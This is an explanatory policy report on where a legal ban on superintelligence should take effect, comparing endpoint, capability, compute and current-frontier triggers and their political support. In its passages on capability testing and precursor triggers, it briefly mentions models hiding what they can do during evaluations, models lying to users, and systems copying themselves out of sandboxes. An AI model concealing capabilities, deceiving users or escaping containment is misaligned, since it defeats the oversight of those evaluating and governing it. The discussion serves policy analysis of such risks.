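# Whether a ban on superintelligence should apply to earlier AI capabilities, and what that would cost in political support

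## What a ban's trigger is and where it can be set

A ban on superintelligence is a proposed law or treaty against building artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms humans at almost any mental work. Campaigners, researchers and some legislators want one because they doubt that anyone could control such a system, and some of them think it could cause human extinction. The ban's drafters have to describe something that nobody has built yet and decide at what point in AI development the ban begins to apply.

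A ban's trigger is the condition that, once met, makes the prohibition apply to an AI system or an activity. In drink-driving law, which is meant to prevent crashes, the trigger is a blood-alcohol level that police can measure at the roadside. Drafters of an AI ban can set the trigger at superintelligence itself (an endpoint trigger) or at something that comes before it (an earlier trigger), such as a particular ability, an amount of computation, or whatever the best models can do today. Advocates of a ban disagree about which to choose, partly over the technical question of how late a ban can take effect and still work, and partly over the political question of how much it can forbid and still pass.

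### The 2025 statement

Much of the argument starts from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released it on 22 October 2025 with signatories ranging from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when there is both "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

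That definition sets a high bar, because "all humans" includes the best person in each field and "essentially all" excludes a system that excels only at mathematics and code. The institute's press release on the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the looser phrase "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every mathematician, programmer and lawyer yet could not run a business for a year might count as superintelligence under the looser wording but not the stricter one. This report uses "superintelligence" in the stricter sense from here on, except where a drafter defines it differently.

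Both conditions must hold before the ban ends, and the signatories don't say who would measure the consensus or the buy-in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says in the press release that this is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, found the clause setting these conditions the most worrying part. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces an exchange in which Ball says he would have kept quiet about a ban that simply said "never", but "until proven safe" troubled him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it.

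The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, and development happens before the system exists. Mowshowitz, who signed, reads the statement as covering any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. On his reading, even a ban that applies only to superintelligence requires someone to predict what a training run will produce. He adds that the loudest objectors tend to think superintelligence is many years away, and that if they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime.

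### From the latest trigger to the earliest

A ban set at superintelligence would leave every lesser system legal, including one that fell just short. To know that a developer had reached superintelligence, a regulator would have to compare the system with the best people at nearly every kind of mental task, and the system would already be running by the time the regulator could confirm it. Some drafters have based the trigger on a system's power instead of its breadth of skill. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill drawn up by the campaign group ControlAI, covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round human authorities. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines superintelligence as any AI good enough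 at thinking that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

Nobody can run that test. The treaty therefore includes a presumption that unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt at superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

One step below superintelligence is expert-level AI, meaning autonomous AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. A ban set here would forbid systems that equal people, not only those that surpass them. Regulators could gather evidence through side-by-side trials against working professionals, which are slow and expensive but possible because the professionals exist. The choice of verb can determine whether a ban applies at this level or only at superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that American legislators Sanders and Casar released in early September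 2026, defined the forbidden system as one whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Although the title names superintelligence, this is in effect an expert-level trigger. By the time they introduced the bill later that month, their definition had become an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

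Automated AI research, where AI systems design, train and test new AI systems, is a different sort of trigger because it concerns what a company does with its models as well as what they can do. It is the best-known example of a precursor capability, an ability that people think leads towards superintelligence. The worry is that each generation of AI will build a better one with less and less human involvement, a loop often called recursive self-improvement. Casar says the bill targets that loop. The sponsors promise an immediate halt to "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" in their press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

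A regulator could not see this from outside. Inspectors would need the company's internal records of which experiments its agents started, who approved them, and who decided what to try next. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Inspectors would also need a threshold to judge those records against. Current systems already do part of this work, so a usable law has to specify how much of it, or which part, is prohibited.

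Other drafters would ban specific dangerous capabilities. The usual example is autonomous replication, where a system copies itself to other machines and keeps itself running there without human help. Such a ban would cover even an otherwise weak system that could do this, but not a highly capable system that couldn't. A technology lawyer argues for triggers of this type in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Her other examples include large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception. Her model is nuclear arms control, where inspectors use precise thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium or a missile that carries 500 kg over 300 km, although those two figures belong more to inspection and export-control rules than to outright bans.

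To test for a dangerous capability, the regulator would put the model in a sealed environment and see whether it shows that capability. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would set up a federal programme whose results would cover self-replication and weaponisation, according to the text on congress.wiki. A model that copies itself out of the sandbox has shown that it can self-replicate, but failure is inconclusive because the testers may not have found the right way to draw the ability out. The model may also be hiding what it can do, which the bill's sponsors thought likely enough to include under "scheming behavior", as LegisLetter's *S. 2938* notes.

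A compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that go into training a model. Training runs above the limit are illegal whatever the resulting model can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives two reasons for such a limit: total training compute largely determines how capable a model becomes, and authorities can control the hardware, either by restricting who gets it or by building limits into how it runs. A compute threshold is the only trigger discussed here that a regulator can check before the model exists, using the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run.

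Proposals set very different limits on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, lists four that give a specific figure. The strictest prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times the strictest limit. Three of the four also set a lower threshold, above which developers would need a licence or have to accept monitoring.

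The 10²⁴ figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They propose monitoring from 10²² FLOP, which they estimate is about a week's work for 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. At that rate, a 10²⁴ run needs 1,600 chips for a week, and a 10²⁷ run needs 100,000 chips for sixteen weeks. An inspector would have a reasonable chance of noticing the larger run.

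Compute is only a proxy for capability. If someone finds a more efficient training method, the same FLOP produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit becomes looser. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that if powerful AI could ever be trained on ordinary consumer hardware, limits on hardware would have to become onerous and would fail sooner anyway. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well. They would also cap post-training, the further training that developers give a finished model, at 10²³ FLOP. No treaty can recall the many models that are already free to download, but this cap might stop people from substantially upgrading them.

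The earliest trigger is a halt at today's most advanced models, which would leave existing models on the market but bar developers from building more capable ones. Proposals of this type usually take the form of a pause that ends when stated conditions are met. The precedent is an open letter of March 2023, also from the Future of Life Institute, whose signatories wanted at least six months without training any system "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's leading model; *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) reprints the passage. The letter didn't specify how to measure "powerful", which a regulator would need to know, and drafters have tended to fall back on compute.

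The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would cover systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head of a new federal department would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released.

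This ordering is rough. Expert-level AI need not come after automated AI research, and a compute threshold can take effect early or late depending on where it is set. Scher and colleagues set their 10²⁴ limit slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they place near the state of the art in August 2025. For new training runs, this is stricter than a halt at the frontier because it would forbid developers from repeating what others had already done, though people could keep using existing models.

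### Adoption times effectiveness

Moving the trigger earlier changes two things at once, and they probably pull in opposite directions. An earlier ban has a better chance of stopping superintelligence, because it steps in while there is still something to stop. It also forbids more, so it is likely to make more enemies on its way through a legislature. A simple formula puts the two together:

protection = chance that the ban is adopted × chance that it works if adopted

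A ban "works" if nobody builds superintelligence before the conditions for lifting the ban are met. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the multiplication.

| Ban (invented numbers) | Chance of adoption | Chance of working if adopted | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint trigger | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Earlier trigger | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.028 |
| Earlier trigger, weaker support | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.014 |

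In the first two rows, the earlier ban has the better chance of both passing and working, even though legislators are less than half as likely to pass it. If its chance of adoption were halved again, from 0.04 to 0.02, the later ban would have the better chance. The two are equal when the earlier ban's chance of adoption is about 0.029 (0.020 divided by 0.70). An earlier ban that is three and a half times as likely to work is the better choice only if the later ban is less than three and a half times as likely to pass. Because the comparison depends on these ratios, two people who agree that both bans are unlikely to succeed can still disagree about which has the better chance.

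The formula treats the bans as alternatives, but in practice a campaign for one may help or hurt the other. It also leaves out timing. The same ban is less likely to work if it passes in five years than if it passes next month, and for an endpoint ban, the delay could leave no time for it to work.

A larger omission from the 0.020 and 0.028 figures is the value of the AI that a ban forbids. An endpoint ban takes away superintelligence and whatever good a safe version might have done. A halt at today's models also takes away every improvement on them, including better medical research tools and software agents, for as long as the halt lasts. A ban can therefore score higher on protection and still be the worse law. This loss has to be weighed separately, and people start to bear it on the day the ban takes effect, whether or not the ban ends up working.

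## The case for keeping the trigger at superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence alone forbids less than one that also covers earlier AI capabilities, and its supporters think this makes it more likely to pass. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, compares it to the American rule that keeps a medicine off the market until it has passed clinical trials. He expects companies to go on building powerful tools for science, medicine and business under such a ban. Governments could even use those tools to compete for economic and military dominance. Only superintelligence would be prohibited until it met agreed safety standards.

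This ban wouldn't take away any AI product that people already use. That mattered to some signers of the institute's 2025 statement. In the comments Hardin collected for the press release, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" that help cure diseases, and objects only to autonomous machines smarter than people. The musician will.i.am also signed, although he has embraced AI in his own work, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. He might have hesitated to support a halt at today's models, which would have denied him better versions of his software.

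A ban on superintelligence alone would most clearly hurt the few companies that have made superintelligence their goal. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American ones to sign the letter, and none did. The letter's narrow wording didn't satisfy every critic either. According to Mowshowitz, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, even though Krishnan doesn't expect superintelligence any time soon.

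An endpoint ban may also be the only kind that a country can sensibly adopt alone. Leahy and Alfour make this argument in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, the campaign group behind the British bill. They think nobody could control a superintelligence, so a country that gives it up loses nothing it could have used. But countries already depend on its precursors, such as chips and today's AI systems. Leahy and Alfour cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has led to breakthroughs in biology, and AI's role in mathematics, software and war. If America alone banned any of these precursors, they argue, China would have no reason to follow. They would restrict precursors only through international agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined.

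Supporters of keeping the trigger at superintelligence also argue that banning one precursor would lead developers to pursue another. If companies couldn't build new data centres, for example, they would spend the money on better algorithms. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, and training an equivalent model now costs about $73.

The argument about acting alone will only persuade a government that shares ControlAI's belief that it could not control a superintelligence. A government that expected to control one would see the ban as giving up the biggest prize. Leahy and Alfour also want a good deal of regulation of AI below the level they would prohibit. They would have countries monitor one another's precursors, and suggest export controls on any country whose data centres exceed a set level.

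Some people have urged Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, to oppose AI art and robotic weapons as well, because "anti-AI" is a simpler message. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the book's website, rejects this advice. It argues that people who disagree about self-driving cars, drones or AI in schools can still agree that humanity shouldn't go extinct, and that a coalition that had to settle those questions first would fall apart. As a precedent, it cites the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a direct line and cooperated on non-proliferation while each still thought the other a terrible threat.

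This argument supports keeping the campaign to one subject more than it supports a late trigger. The draft treaty on the same website sets limits that begin well before superintelligence, and people can support a limit on training compute without having a view on AI art. But such a limit affects a cancer researcher who is hoping for a better model next year, so an early trigger can bring back some of the disagreements that a narrow campaign avoids. Even the 2025 statement, which was only thirty words long, lost potential signatories. One commenter under Tegmark's post, who had signed an earlier statement on extinction risk, would have signed this one too but objected to its condition about public buy-in, because votes and polls seemed a poor way to make a critical decision.

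According to its preamble, the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures object. In game theory, an opinion is common knowledge when people share it, know that the others share it, and know that the others know this. An official who privately fears superintelligence keeps quiet if she thinks her colleagues would laugh, and so do any colleagues in the same position. A public list of names lets them discover one another. Tegmark mentions someone at a top AI company who would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career. Tegmark now invites such people to tell him privately that they will sign if, say, ten colleagues do, so that nobody has to go first. A short, narrow demand suits this purpose because it makes clear what each signer supports, whereas people could sign a long list of demands because of any one of them.

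### Who signed in 2025 and in 2023

The Future of Life Institute had more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of the launch. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported more than 50,000 in a newsletter soon afterwards, and a list of open letters that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2026 or later gives 134,015. These totals are a poor guide to how much of the political spectrum the signatories cover, because anyone with an email address can sign and other groups sent in names. Of the 71,390 signatures the institute had counted at one point, 5,000 came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

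The prominent signatories are better evidence. Hardin lists five Nobel laureates, including Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. The religious signatories include Walter Kim, another evangelical leader, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Others who signed include Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; Mary Robinson, the former Irish president; and Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman. The signatories from the American right include Bannon, once Donald Trump's White House strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. According to Castanet, the organisers included the two men to appeal to Trump's movement, at a time when Trump's staff wanted fewer limits on AI.

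The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked AI labs for an immediate six-month halt, had more than 1,100 signatures at launch and now has 31,810. Kahn (2023), in Fortune, first named signatories from the technology industry: Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp, and Connor Leahy, who then ran an AI lab and now argues for ControlAI's endpoint ban. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* also names two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

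No major lab paused after the 2023 letter, and Musk later founded his own lab, xAI, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Mowshowitz declined to sign the letter but was initially glad it existed, which he now calls a mistake. He says opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted a pause then and still wanted one. If he is right, a premature demand can fail and also make the next one harder to win. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) is more pessimistic and questions whether a new petition would fare any better, since the labs ignored the last one. The 2025 statement hasn't produced a prohibition yet either.

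The 2025 statement may have drawn a wider range of names than the 2023 letter for reasons other than its later trigger. ChatGPT was only four months old in March 2023, and by October 2025 people had seen two and a half more years of progress. The organisers had also run one campaign already and had sought out conservatives. The texts differ in other ways too. The 2023 letter asked labs for a pause of at least six months, while the 2025 statement calls for an open-ended prohibition and doesn't say who should impose it. Any of these differences could have led Bannon to sign. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed both, so the choice of trigger doesn't seem to have been decisive for them.

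Two texts from 2023 allow a somewhat cleaner comparison. In May, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. It had no trigger because it proposed no ban. Its signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran three of the labs that the March letter had asked to pause. AI had barely changed in those two months, so the difference in who signed is probably due in large part to how much each text asked for. Asking for less does seem to bring in more people. But the statement committed the lab heads to no policy, and they did not sign when the institute proposed a ban, even one triggered only at superintelligence.

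### What a campaign asks for and what a law contains

Critics complain that the 2025 statement doesn't define its terms as a law would. Tegmark answers that experts and legislators can settle the wording once the political will for a ban exists. Arguing with Dean Ball, he used the example of child labour, which people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He has a point, since inspectors can recognise a child at work but nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

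Katalina Hernandez's *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban needs precise thresholds. A commenter replied with a closer parallel, the US federal assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004. Its champions asked simply for a ban on assault weapons, yet the law itself prohibited many specific "precursors". The commenter suggested that a call to ban AGI need not contain every detail that would satisfy a lawyer.

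Hernandez partly agreed. She thinks campaigns should talk about extinction, but she worries about campaigners who, when a legislator asks what exactly to prohibit, can only repeat that it should be anything that leads to extinction. The gun law listed models, features and magazines of more than ten rounds, and she doubts that its advocates had no answer when asked for specifics. She has found some members of PauseAI, an activist group, clearer. They want to halt development at its current level, which gives a drafter something concrete, though she isn't sure it is politically feasible.

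Another commenter thinks the gun law shows how drafting goes wrong. Lawmakers wanted to reduce gun deaths but let hunters keep their rifles, some of which are more powerful than the guns the law was meant to ban. Apart from limiting how many shots someone could fire before reloading, the law distinguished guns largely by appearance, and the AR-15 rifle spread anyway. The commenter gives no figures on deaths, but a law on superintelligence could have the same flaw if drafters chose features that are easy to define over features that make AI dangerous. The commenter would rather convince the leaders of America and China that superintelligence would kill them and their children, and have them forbid a long list of activities, along with any new route to superintelligence that someone discovers.

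Hernandez replied that this is how a ban fails, because company lawyers have the job of finding a way around the written text, whatever the leaders feel. People who worked on the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI had told her that the drafts grew weaker each time the big labs commented.

The exchange gives campaigners a good reason to keep superintelligence in the slogan. Legislators have no reason from it to make superintelligence the ban's trigger, because the drafters of the gun law had to translate its name into features that a court could check. A campaign could collect signatures against superintelligence and then propose an earlier trigger to legislators, though some supporters might find that they had backed a broader ban than they intended.

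### Whether the wording is too vague

An OpenAI employee who commented under Tegmark's post won't sign because the statement is vague and hard to put into practice. The employee says people don't agree on what superintelligence is, let alone on what counts as developing it rather than AI in general. A prohibition would probably drive companies or nations to work in secret, which would be terrible for safety. Ball objects that any workable version would be much less pleasant to sign. As Mowshowitz understands him, Ball thinks stopping everyone from building superintelligence would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power.

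The blogger Scott Alexander defends vague statements of intent. He argues that people first establish that many of them care, and then come up with specific plans. He also asks why the version Ball fears would be worse than doing nothing. Under Tegmark's post, another commenter points out that a strong consensus can work without any law, as when biologists held off from some genetic engineering around the Asilomar conference of 1975, or when space agencies accepted guidelines against contaminating other planets. A commenter on Hernandez's post who works in Tokyo describes how Japan's tax authority penalises companies that obey the letter of the law but defy its spirit. It publishes answers to companies' questions so that they know roughly what is allowed, but those answers don't protect anyone who exploits a loophole in bad faith. An AI regulator that worked the same way could use a loose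 definition.

Alexander's defence works well for a petition, but the other examples give less support to a law triggered only at superintelligence. The biologists knew which kinds of experiment they had agreed to postpone. A tax authority can check a company's books after the year ends and still recover the money, but a regulator that waited to see whether a system was superintelligent might not get a chance to correct the mistake. A loose definition could still work if the regulator could intervene on suspicion, long before anyone had built a superintelligent system, but in practice that would be an earlier trigger chosen by the regulator.

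### Whether the coalition is deep enough

Mowshowitz tells critics of a ban on superintelligence alone that it might barely affect AI for years. A sceptic could reply that this is why so many people signed. Pastors, generals and musicians have not yet had to choose between the ban and something they want. They would have to choose when superintelligence looked close, which is also when it would look most valuable and its developers would have the most money to spend fighting the ban.

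Some supporters of a ban would never allow superintelligence, while others would build it once it was safe. One commenter on Tegmark's post says both groups should recommend the same policy for now. That seems right, at least until somebody claims to have met the conditions for lifting the ban.

Signing has also put some people in a difficult position. Bannon and Beck opposed the policy of a White House they otherwise tend to support, and the employee who spoke to Tegmark thought his career was at stake. The alliance has also lasted. In March 2026, Dawn reports, Bannon and Beck joined the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several faith groups in backing a declaration of 34 principles, including criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm. In September, *Scoop* (Curi, Axios, 2026) reported that Bannon and Sanders would appear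 together at a "pro-human" AI event with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher.

The declaration complicates the case for keeping the trigger at superintelligence. Its text, which appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence but also says nobody should design AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, which are earlier triggers. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned that a coalition against superintelligence would not survive a bundle of other issues, but the coalition behind the declaration included the left, the right and churches, and it accepted 34 principles at once. Campaigners therefore have less need to keep the trigger at superintelligence to hold these members' support, unless the members didn't mean what they endorsed, in which case their signatures on the 2025 statement may also be weak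 evidence of support.

Other campaigners are already seeking public support for limits that would apply before superintelligence. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign fronted by online video creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers, asks people to support "a global slowdown through international agreements". But signing that pledge, like signing the 2025 statement, requires no sacrifice. None of these texts has yet required a union, a church or a broadcaster to give up an AI product it wanted. A vote on a bill that stopped the next generation of models would show more about how committed the coalition is than another hundred thousand signatures.

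## The case for an earlier trigger

Most laws can be enforced after someone breaks them. Police can arrest a burglar after the burglary, and the courts are still there to try him. People who want an earlier trigger think superintelligence is different, because the first system built in violation of the ban might kill everyone, or at least leave nobody able to enforce the law, so the ban would have to stop the developer before the system exists.

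A company may not know that it is about to break a ban on superintelligence. Companies learn what a model can do by training it and then testing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that nobody has a reliable way to predict when a dangerous ability will appear. A company could train a superintelligence without intending to and find out weeks later, or never, if its testers missed the ability.

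By that point it may be much harder to stop the system. A regulator has to watch large clusters of chips to prevent a training run, but once a dangerous model exists, the regulator also has to control the machines that could run it. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive measures. They worry most about a model that can do AI research, because it could find more efficient training methods and make any limit on hardware less effective. Delay also gives chips time to spread and governments time to build secret data centres.

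The strength of this argument depends on how quickly AI would advance through the final stage before superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems do AI research themselves, they might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Legislatures and treaty negotiators rarely act within months. An endpoint ban would have a better chance if this stage took ten years and gave plenty of warning, especially on Mowshowitz's broad reading. But that reading relies on the kind of prediction that Scher and colleagues think nobody can make.

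The argument also doesn't establish how early the trigger needs to be. A trigger one year before superintelligence and a trigger at today's models would both act before the harm, but the second would forbid much more AI.

### Why a lawyer rejects bans defined by their outcome

Katalina Hernandez makes the legal version of this argument in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025. She kept seeing proposed bans that defined AGI as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. She argues that such a ban can't apply until the damage is done.

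A court could in principle forbid something because it might cause extinction. But the court would have to decide how likely extinction was, and a company could easily find an expert witness who put the chance near zero. One commenter objected that most of the proposals he hears about limit training compute or chips instead. Hernandez conceded that her claim was too broad and said she had meant to describe how campaigners talk.

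She wants strict liability, which makes a company responsible for a forbidden state of affairs regardless of its intent or how careful it was. European and American law already has roughly similar rules. EU data protection law lets regulators fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has stolen any data. A European manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every possible care. An American firm that supplies restricted software without a licence commits an offence regardless of its motives.

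Courts already work with vague definitions when they decide whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, and they sometimes get it wrong. Hernandez thinks society can tolerate those errors, and that the threat of prison keeps most people from coming close to either crime. She expects a ban on AGI to be weaker on both counts, because legislators would probably copy the EU's AI Act. That law prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems, such as those that score citizens on their social behaviour, and punishes violations mainly with fines. A company may still build a prohibited system and keep it in-house. A superintelligence ban with the same gap would fail to cover development, the most important step, since a system nobody could control would be dangerous before it went on sale.

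She uses tax law to illustrate how companies would treat a vague line. A multinational's lawyers work out exactly what the rules permit, and the company goes right up to that limit, with audited books to prove it complied. She guesses that such companies get away with about 80% of what the law was supposed to prevent. A company can also weigh a possible fine against the profit from breaking the rule, and European data protection officers commonly tell her that big companies already do this. She also worries that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules.

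Hernandez would therefore follow the model of the nuclear treaties and prohibit specific precursor capabilities. She stresses that her examples, such as autonomous replication and systematic deception, are not formal proposals.

Her examples would need a lot of work before they could go into a law. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models already lie to their users, so a drafter would have to decide how much lying counts as systematic. Depending on how strict that definition is, the law could outlaw products that millions of people use or might never apply to anything.

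Precision also has a weakness, as her tax example shows, because a company's lawyers can see exactly how far they can go. Hernandez makes this complaint about compute limits, which she calls a blunt proxy that companies would learn to get around, although she accepts that a limit on chips is more workable than a ban on "extinction-risk AI". But a company could also game a capability test, for instance by training its model to fail the replication test while keeping most of the underlying skill.

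A precise line helps more if it sits well short of the danger, because a company can then work right up to it without breaking the rule or endangering anyone. One commenter on the post recommends doing this by starting with a definition that is too broad and narrowing it as understanding improves. The commenter's reasons are that nobody knows where the real danger begins, and that waiting for an accurate definition uses up the time in which a ban could still work.

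Another commenter goes further and would treat every system as AGI unless its developer can show that it can't be, perhaps because the developer trained it only on narrow data, such as protein structures. A critic replied that the same logic would make a glass of tap water a nuclear weapon. The commenter answered that physicists could measure how much material a bomb needs, whereas nobody has measured the equivalent for AI. That is a fair reason for caution, but the proposal puts the whole burden of proof on developers, including many whose models have never worried anyone.

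### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published the most detailed proposal for an early trigger in November 2025. In the 2026 conference version, they present it as an example of how the prohibition in the 2025 statement could work in practice. The proposed agreement's limits begin below models that companies had already released, which might surprise a signatory who thought the statement would ban only superintelligence.

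They would rather have limited training by what the finished model can do. Nobody can know this beforehand, so they based their rules on the amount of compute used in training instead.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors approve the run beforehand and may monitor it; developers use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions |
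| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run in the middle band, in writing and on site. The two countries would also form the first executive council, where either could veto a change to the limits. A technical body under the council could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

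Scher and colleagues set their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, to leave room for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four years, and developers could then train it without exceeding the limit. A single discovery can also use up much of the margin. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

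The agreement therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and methods for spreading a training run over many small sites that inspectors might miss. It also covers improvements to AI chips and to how they are made. Officials would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which nobody may do, fund, publish or teach. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to make this conceivable.

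Countries would also have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Someone who hid a 16-chip cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the other parties could impose sanctions on it, sabotage its systems or, as a last resort, destroy its AI hardware by military force.

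A lot of AI would remain legal. People could keep using existing models, and factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked the chips. Researchers could build specialised systems for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling or robotics. Officials could even allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP for uses such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

The boundary between specialised and general research may be hard to enforce. A chemist who finds a cheaper way to train a drug-discovery model may also have found a cheaper way to train a chatbot. Scher and colleagues propose that officials rule on such cases and update the categories over time, and they concede that the restrictions might have to be somewhat broad within AI. The chemist would need permission to publish, which officials could refuse.

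Their permission to keep running existing models also rests on their judgement in August 2025 that those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much just by running. They add that inspectors would find it much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an old one is doing forbidden research. If companies can make rapid progress using models they already have, the agreement would need the more invasive controls that its early trigger was supposed to avoid.

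Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and that neither America nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. The drawbacks they list include losing useful AI that would otherwise be built, losing America's lead and risking government abuse of the monitoring. They still hope that leaders would act if they came to accept even a 10% chance of extinction. They estimate that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

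Under the formula of adoption times effectiveness, the agreement scores low on adoption and, if its drafters are right, high on effectiveness. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. But building political support takes time, and they say the agreement could become less effective as AI advances. They propose adopting it in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries. This is probably the only realistic way to start, but the agreement might restrain very little for the first few years, and an early trigger loses much of its advantage if it takes effect late.

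### Halting at today's capability

Some campaigners would halt AI development at current capabilities. The PauseAI members Hernandez spoke to described that level in terms similar to those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One argument for this position is that people have used today's models for some time and survived, which is better evidence of safety than anyone has for the next generation. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they use the record of existing models to judge how much compute appears safe.

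A limit at or below the current level also has a precedent in arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of ships they had already built. A halt at today's capability would demand less, since companies could keep every model they have.

Current capability is a less stable line than it sounds, though. Users sometimes discover ways of prompting an old model that make it much better at a task, and Scher and colleagues want officials to watch for this even after training has stopped. The limit also depends on when someone proposes it. A halt at the current level demanded a year after September 2025 would permit everything that developers had built since a campaigner made the same demand that month. A bill that took two years to pass would have to fix the level on a particular date, and companies would have a strong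 incentive to finish their largest training runs before that date.

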